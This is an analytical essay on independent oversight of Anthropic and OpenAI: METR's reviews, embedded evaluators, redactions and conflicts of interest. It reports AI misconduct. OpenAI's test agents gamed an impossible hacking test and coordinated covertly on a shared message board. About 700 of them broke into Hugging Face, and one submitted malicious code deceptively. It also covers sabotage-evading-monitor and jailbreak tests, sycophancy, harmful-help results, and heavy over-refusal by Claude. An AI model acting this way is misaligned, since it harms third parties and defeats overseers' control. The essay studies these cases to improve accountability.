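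The survey was poorly suited to that purpose. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% had to give the same answer. Five participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

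Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly given the lower answer. The accurate result was that, after follow-up, 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered directly. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR also objects that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for example if humans chose the direction and AI did everything else.

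METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed anyway because of its own test results, and because nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research in the months since its release. The absence of such reports after release cannot serve as evidence for models that stay inside the company.

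METR published two reviews of each report, one of the original text and one that took account of Anthropic's corrections, and METR (2026) recommended the original to readers. Publishing both lets outsiders see what an evaluator has changed. Anthropic's revision of the sabotage report led METR to drop two significant and six minor issues. METR gave one supporting claim a better rating in the March version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but was still uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals.

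Anthropic had the right to veto either review, which METR accepted because the process was still a pilot. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it never appeared. In the end, Anthropic's check led METR to reword one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. METR said it wanted to limit Anthropic's right to redact future reviews.

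### What Anthropic's policy promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required an outside review only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic deemed its own risk report "significantly redacted", according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. GovAI describes "highly capable" as a very high bar.

In version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in April 2026, Anthropic authorized the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the company's directors, to request reviews of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This makes the reviews modestly more independent, since management can no longer choose the reviewers alone. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, applied to the August risk report. It has separate provisions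 on the selection of reviewers, their access and timing, and what a review should contain.

Anthropic has always been able to revise the policy, so these provisions bind it only as long as it keeps them. It can also revise the criteria for a review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company updated the policy's threshold for automated AI research between its previous risk report and the August one. METR examined the August report against the updated threshold.

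### The August claim and METR's measurements

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

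In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version that METR read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

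The public sentence was true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell the two numbers apart, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor who checked only the sentence's accuracy might have passed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

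METR's longer study appeared on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for the study from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and analyzed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models' scores rose before and after October 2025. The comparison included three unreleased models, which completed training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence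 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on the choice of analysis, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternatives gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models, which would explain the gap.

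METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current effect. This estimate is the least secure part of the study because METR relied partly on interviews and informal polls. Employees using the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR had criticized Anthropic in the spring for relying on a staff survey, and it acknowledged that these answers were also hard to interpret.

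Overall, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is too wide to establish that Anthropic had passed a threshold of 2, but it also makes a confident claim that it had not hard to defend.

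### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the study, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

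Redactions had mattered much less in METR's pilot assessment that spring, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the November redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. The argument has some force, but both reasons favor hiding the same facts, so an outsider cannot tell how much Anthropic would have published if safety had been its only concern.

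METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed about what it meant. A second evaluator with the same access could therefore have been valuable. It would have served the same purpose as Gujarat's backchecks without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

The study also shows that an audit opinion can quickly become outdated. When METR published its review of the July models in November, Anthropic had already trained two newer ones.

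### Did the reviews change what Anthropic disclosed?

On November 10, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI progress. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news brief citing the Financial Times, reports that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is unclear whether METR forced the admission, because the order of events suggests that it did but the wording of the filing gives reason for doubt.

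Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This was a legitimate basis because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. This basis also allowed Anthropic to accept the consequences of crossing the threshold without conceding that its August statement had been misleading.

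Anthropic's own estimates had been public for weeks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, cites two from system cards released before METR's study. The figures in the table do not all measure the same thing, but they show how close Anthropic's and METR's estimates already were.

| Estimate of acceleration, 2026 | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Below 2 |
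| One indicator in Anthropic's private report, as calculated by METR | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's study | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, before METR's study | About 1.7 |
| METR's analysis of test scores, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgment, November | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

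Other signs suggest that Anthropic was changing its mind anyway. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led less than 1% of that work in February. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The filing was part of a share sale, and a company can face legal liability for what it tells investors, so Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted the disclosure whatever METR found.

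METR's review probably affected the timing of Anthropic's disclosure, but there is no way to know whether Anthropic would have made it without the review. Anthropic must have known of the findings before November 5, since it redacted the text. Once METR had published them, it would have been awkward for Anthropic to say nothing, especially after METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. On the day of publication, McCandlish promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

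METR's influence is easier to establish in smaller matters. Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure in 2025 because METR asked for details, and it revised the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in response to METR's comments. In both cases METR recorded its objections and the changes Anthropic then made.

### How developers respond to outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined whether developers generally act on what outsiders find. Stephen Casper and three colleagues extracted 1,120 distinct findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met the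 researchers' criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no such response in 154 cases, or 86%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

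The 86% includes any problem that a company fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so it is not the share of findings that developers ignored. Corrections to a safety report, like those METR obtained, would probably not count as responses either, because they change a document, not the model. The true response rate is therefore likely to be higher than 14%, perhaps much higher, though people outside a company cannot tell an unannounced fix from no fix.

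The researchers suggest borrowing from the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, where formal rules set how a company must respond to a finding and how someone verifies the fix. Anthropic and METR do some of this informally, since METR publishes a second review after Anthropic makes corrections.

### METR's own independence

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four of its reviews. Readers cannot tell from this how often METR would agree with an unsound conclusion, because all four may have been sound. METR's readiness to criticize does not prove its independence either, because outsiders cannot see any criticism it softened or left out. Readers therefore have to look at METR's incentives.

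KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. It therefore doesn't have to win the next contract, although donors can also have stakes in AI companies, an objection Bak-Coleman raised about evaluators in general. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers measure model use. METR says it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so some of its other work also benefits from the companies' goodwill. Anthropic supplied the tokens for the autumn study, and METR used them mostly to analyze data.

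METR has also had a case similar to Bak-Coleman's hypothetical evaluator with a job offer from the developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that one member of the autumn team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure and a second reviewer are sensible precautions, but they do not stop such offers from attracting others in a small field.

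METR also advised on the first version of the framework. An organization that helped create this kind of policy may be slow to conclude that the whole approach is inadequate, even if it freely criticizes how a company applies it.

METR also depends on developers for access, and it noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect that access in future. Working with several developers, including on OpenAI's internal monitoring, should make it less dependent on any one of them, but none of them has to give it access again.

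For the autumn study, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer. Anthropic, which controlled the study's scope, dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR could still report on acceleration. Anthropic had already stated publicly that safety work received around 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development in one week of July, but METR's study did not verify that figure.

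## Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI: payment, access and publication

METR has also worked for OpenAI, again without a fee and within a scope the developer helped to set. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to find out how the agents had behaved. Within weeks of their report, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside assessors work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. An embedded assessor can see evidence that no safety report contains, but the developer still chooses the assessor, may pay it and can influence what it publishes.

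### The Hugging Face report

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced the break-in to a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood, was on contract to METR. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the targets, which the test's makers had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could use a shared software store as a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

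OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by the simpler rule of whether the agent had interacted with the message board. To check that this set was complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A financial auditor might test a set of records in much the same way. The researchers could not have done this test with the first selection.

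The assessors still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The credits funded the investigation and did not enrich METR, but they made the researchers dependent on OpenAI's models. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the attackers. These agents made some errors that went unnoticed for a while, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary did not make clear that an attacker had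 been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed seven questions with the researchers. It asked for one of the seven, whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehavior. That was a fair question, since the impossible tasks did push agents toward cheating, although the answer also moves some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test. The scope left out several matters that a reader might care about more:

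- the unauthorized message boards that agents had used in training since May
- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13
- the performance of OpenAI's safeguards
- the adequacy of its plans to prevent a repeat.

The researchers therefore could not say whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside report. OpenAI writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis, and that it hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so the outside report is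 not an audit opinion on OpenAI's.

### What OpenAI removed and what the authors disclosed

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the outside report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the authors paraphrased others. It also cut some figures and some details of how the internal model was trained and used. The stated reason was intellectual property. The authors state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

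The declaration is useful because it shows readers how much the cuts matter, but it does not cover the other changes. After OpenAI commented on the draft, the authors made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers cannot compare the final version with the draft, whereas they could compare the two versions METR published of its reviews of Claude Opus 4.6.

In a footnote, the authors explain that METR relies on good working relationships with companies. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They write that these considerations affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Few auditors admit to such pressure in print. The footnote doesn't show how strong the effect was, but it suggests that the pressure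 is more likely to have influenced what the report emphasizes than findings such as the count of messages on the board.

One reader, commenting on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictions. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes, has, and suggested that legislators consider requiring both after severe incidents. METR and Redwood also found several gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. However, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

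### Anthropic hires a business partner

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay to bring in embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named its first embedded assessor, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty is to attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended and test their safeguards.

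Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the work.

Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of other business together. In December 2025, they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Accenture uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than any other customer. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture launched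 a security product powered by Claude in March 2026, and that it expected its work with key AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double within a year.

Accenture's business ties to Anthropic probably matter more than the fee. Accenture advises its clients to use Claude and sells them services built on it, so a finding that Claude was unsafe would damage Accenture's sales. A pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie proposed would remove the fee as a source of pressure, but Accenture would still have an interest in Claude's reputation.

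### The open letter and the replies to it

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter appeared on the day Anthropic announced the partnership. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, was among the first signers, and the letter had more than 200 signers by October. They call for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Besides the conditions on ownership, other business, payment and editorial control described earlier, they ask for broad access and protection from retaliation.

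Anthropic's funding of Accenture need not breach the letter if the fee does not depend on the findings. The joint business group is much harder to reconcile with the ban on other significant business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* makes the same comparison.

Anthropic conceded part of the case in its announcement, writing that funding should in the long term come from pooled or government sources and that it was paying Accenture itself because the work was important and urgent. It also said that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI was an advantage. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical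 because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. None of these replies explains why the joint business group should not count as a conflict of interest.

Four weeks later, Anthropic set out its own test of independence. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French report on the same post, adds that they should not depend on that company financially or operationally. A large consulting firm can do a lot of business with a developer without depending on it, and would then pass Anthropic's test but fail the letter's. Anthropic's version has some merit, because a firm with many clients can survive losing one, but the firm may still be reluctant to lose that business.

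### The talks over editorial control

In September Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

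The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said two precautions were under discussion: having company employees observe the embedded teams at work, and barring embedded evaluators from working at another developer at the same time.

Anthropic replied that the Reuters report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, the evaluators controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. A right to approve reports is a form of editorial control, so Anthropic's reply confirms part of what Reuters reported. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that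 evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Approving a text is different from redacting it, as OpenAI says, but how much the difference matters depends on how much counts as confidential. Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Another person familiar with past dealings said information the companies treat as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. A developer allowed only to redact could therefore still remove the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion, though not the conclusion itself. Tom's Guide describes a looser arrangement for METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic could review and edit the summary but METR approved the final text.

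Barring evaluators from working at two developers would protect secrets, but it would make them more dependent on a single developer and less able to compare practices. Few organizations can do this work, so dividing them among the developers would also leave each developer with fewer to choose from. By mid-November, METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the companies adopted a bar, it would need to apply to individual evaluators, not whole organizations.

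### Six METR employees at Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR the employee-like access that Amodei had promised. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

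METR's team may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The team also works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. These measures address concerns about leaks while still allowing METR to work for Anthropic's rivals.

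Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information. In METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, by contrast, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The new terms should make it easier for readers to tell whether a redaction was necessary, provided METR is willing to object publicly.

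The Straits Times reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence from Anthropic, citing METR's ties to the company's investors and staff.

Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators at the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The highest tier, which METR occupies, combines employee-like access with similar publication rights. SecureBio, at the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has announced this review, so readers would notice if it blocked publication, but they probably wouldn't notice if it had made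 its approval conditional on milder wording.

In October, Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as being at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. These seem to include its partnership with Accenture, which Anthropic had presented in September as a step toward embedding evaluators with the same access as an employee. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, therefore seems to have had weaker rights than METR, which it does not pay.

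Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because banks and AI developers both know more about their own risks than any outsider does. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners report to an authority that can order the bank to change its behavior, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

### OpenAI's four assessors

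OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, with four assessors. It presented the program as support for its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
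| Apollo Research, a safety research lab | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
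| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check alignment after the main phase of training | Six weeks, with a broader eight-week study intended for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Training runs, to find and correct undesired behavior | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

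Apollo's work comes closest to an attestation because it starts from four claims that could be false. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will report its methods, its conclusions and any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

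Goodfire's role looks more like consulting. thezvi compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help with finding faults in training may well make OpenAI's models safer, but if it later gave an opinion on those models, it would be reviewing its own work.

In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior, including the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR's freedom to choose its own searches and experiments is valuable, but it applies to only one training run, so a clean result would provide little evidence about models that OpenAI trained in other ways.

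thezvi also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will examine models, tests and safeguards, so the program has no compliance review of the kind that Homewood and colleagues describe. Transluce may come nearest to one in 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results inform decisions to release a model.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

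In September Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers thought the November program fell far short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. She suggested that someone who could discuss company matters only with approved colleagues, and had no Slack, would not have the access of an employee.

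OpenAI draws up the list of staff whom Apollo may interview. If someone who is not on the list approaches Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can likewise speak only to researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

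Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Confirmation matters because employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an auditor should not rely on one interview. But OpenAI controls many of the records Apollo would need to establish the information independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they could not tell whether it was serious.

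OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

The critics are right that the access falls short of Altman's promise, since an ordinary employee can read internal messages and talk to colleagues without asking the company first. Ahmad's defense has some merit. An assessor checking one training run needs the model's saved versions and the records of its behavior far more than office chat, and access to each extra system adds a risk of leaks. But this argument works only when the assessor already knows what to look for. Von Arx pointed out that conversations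 with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. Internal messages could also show whether safety staff had raised a concern that never reached the official record.

Anthropic's access terms for METR are closer to what both companies promised. OpenAI is using more assessors, which could bring in a wider range of methods, but each sees a smaller part of the company.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

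The rules on talking to staff matter more because OpenAI had announced a month earlier, on October 9, that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

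The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

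Outsiders cannot decide between the two accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. Both could be partly true. An employee assigned to help an evaluator can still share more than the rules permit, especially if the rules are unclear, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against employees who criticize the company.

Korbak and Balesni later also criticized the November program. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissal, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment. Both have a grievance against their former employer, but OpenAI's published terms support their view that the access is narrower than Altman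 promised.

Whoever is right about the dismissals, OpenAI's staff may tell the next assessor less, because they have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with an evaluator. An assessor can easily mistake silence for the absence of a problem, which would raise the false clean rate even if the assessor were careful and honest. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce the risk to employees who speak. Apollo's terms offer less protection, because an employee who is not on the approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo until OpenAI knows about it.

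## Anthropic and OpenAI testing each other: the reviewer as competitor

METR depends on developers for access, and Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A rival developer has less reason to please the company it reviews and employs some of the few people who know how to find faults in a frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI tried this kind of review in the summer of 2025. They later discussed a second, more formal round, but seem to have dropped the idea.

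### The 2025 exercise

In June and early July 2025, each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, as well as o3 and o4-mini, which reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison, and both published their results on August 27. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results now matter mainly as evidence about this kind of review.

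Each company used the other's public API, the interface paying customers use to connect their software to a model. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models that would have blocked the tests. The reviewers therefore saw little more than a customer could, and had no training records, interviews or unreleased models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic also had to leave out tests that rely on a model's private reasoning. OpenAI's report, by contrast, quotes Claude's reasoning at length.

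This was model testing, not attestation. Neither company checked a claim in the other's safety reports or gave an opinion against criteria.

### What each company found

Anthropic mainly used an AI agent, built on Claude, that posed as users and invented difficult situations for the model being tested. Claude also scored the conversations, with the tested model's name hidden in nearly all cases. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave simulated users detailed help with bomb recipes, spyware and plans for terrorist attacks, usually after a simple, direct request. Opus 4 gave some of the same help but resisted more. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, which were especially common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, the model eventually encouraged a user's apparent delusions.

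OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude obeyed the right instructions and resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and whether it made up facts or schemed. The table gives the main results from both companies.

| Tester | Behavior tested | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped most readily; o3 was about as cautious as Sonnet 4 | Anthropic did not test the filters around OpenAI's products |
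| Anthropic | Sabotaging a task without a monitor noticing | Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's | Most of the gap came from how well each model worked with Anthropic's software |
| OpenAI | Following the operator's instructions when a user pushes against them | Claude did slightly better than o3 | OpenAI had designed the attacks against its own models |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini | Grading errors explained most of the gap |
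| OpenAI | Making up facts | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors | The models could not search the web |
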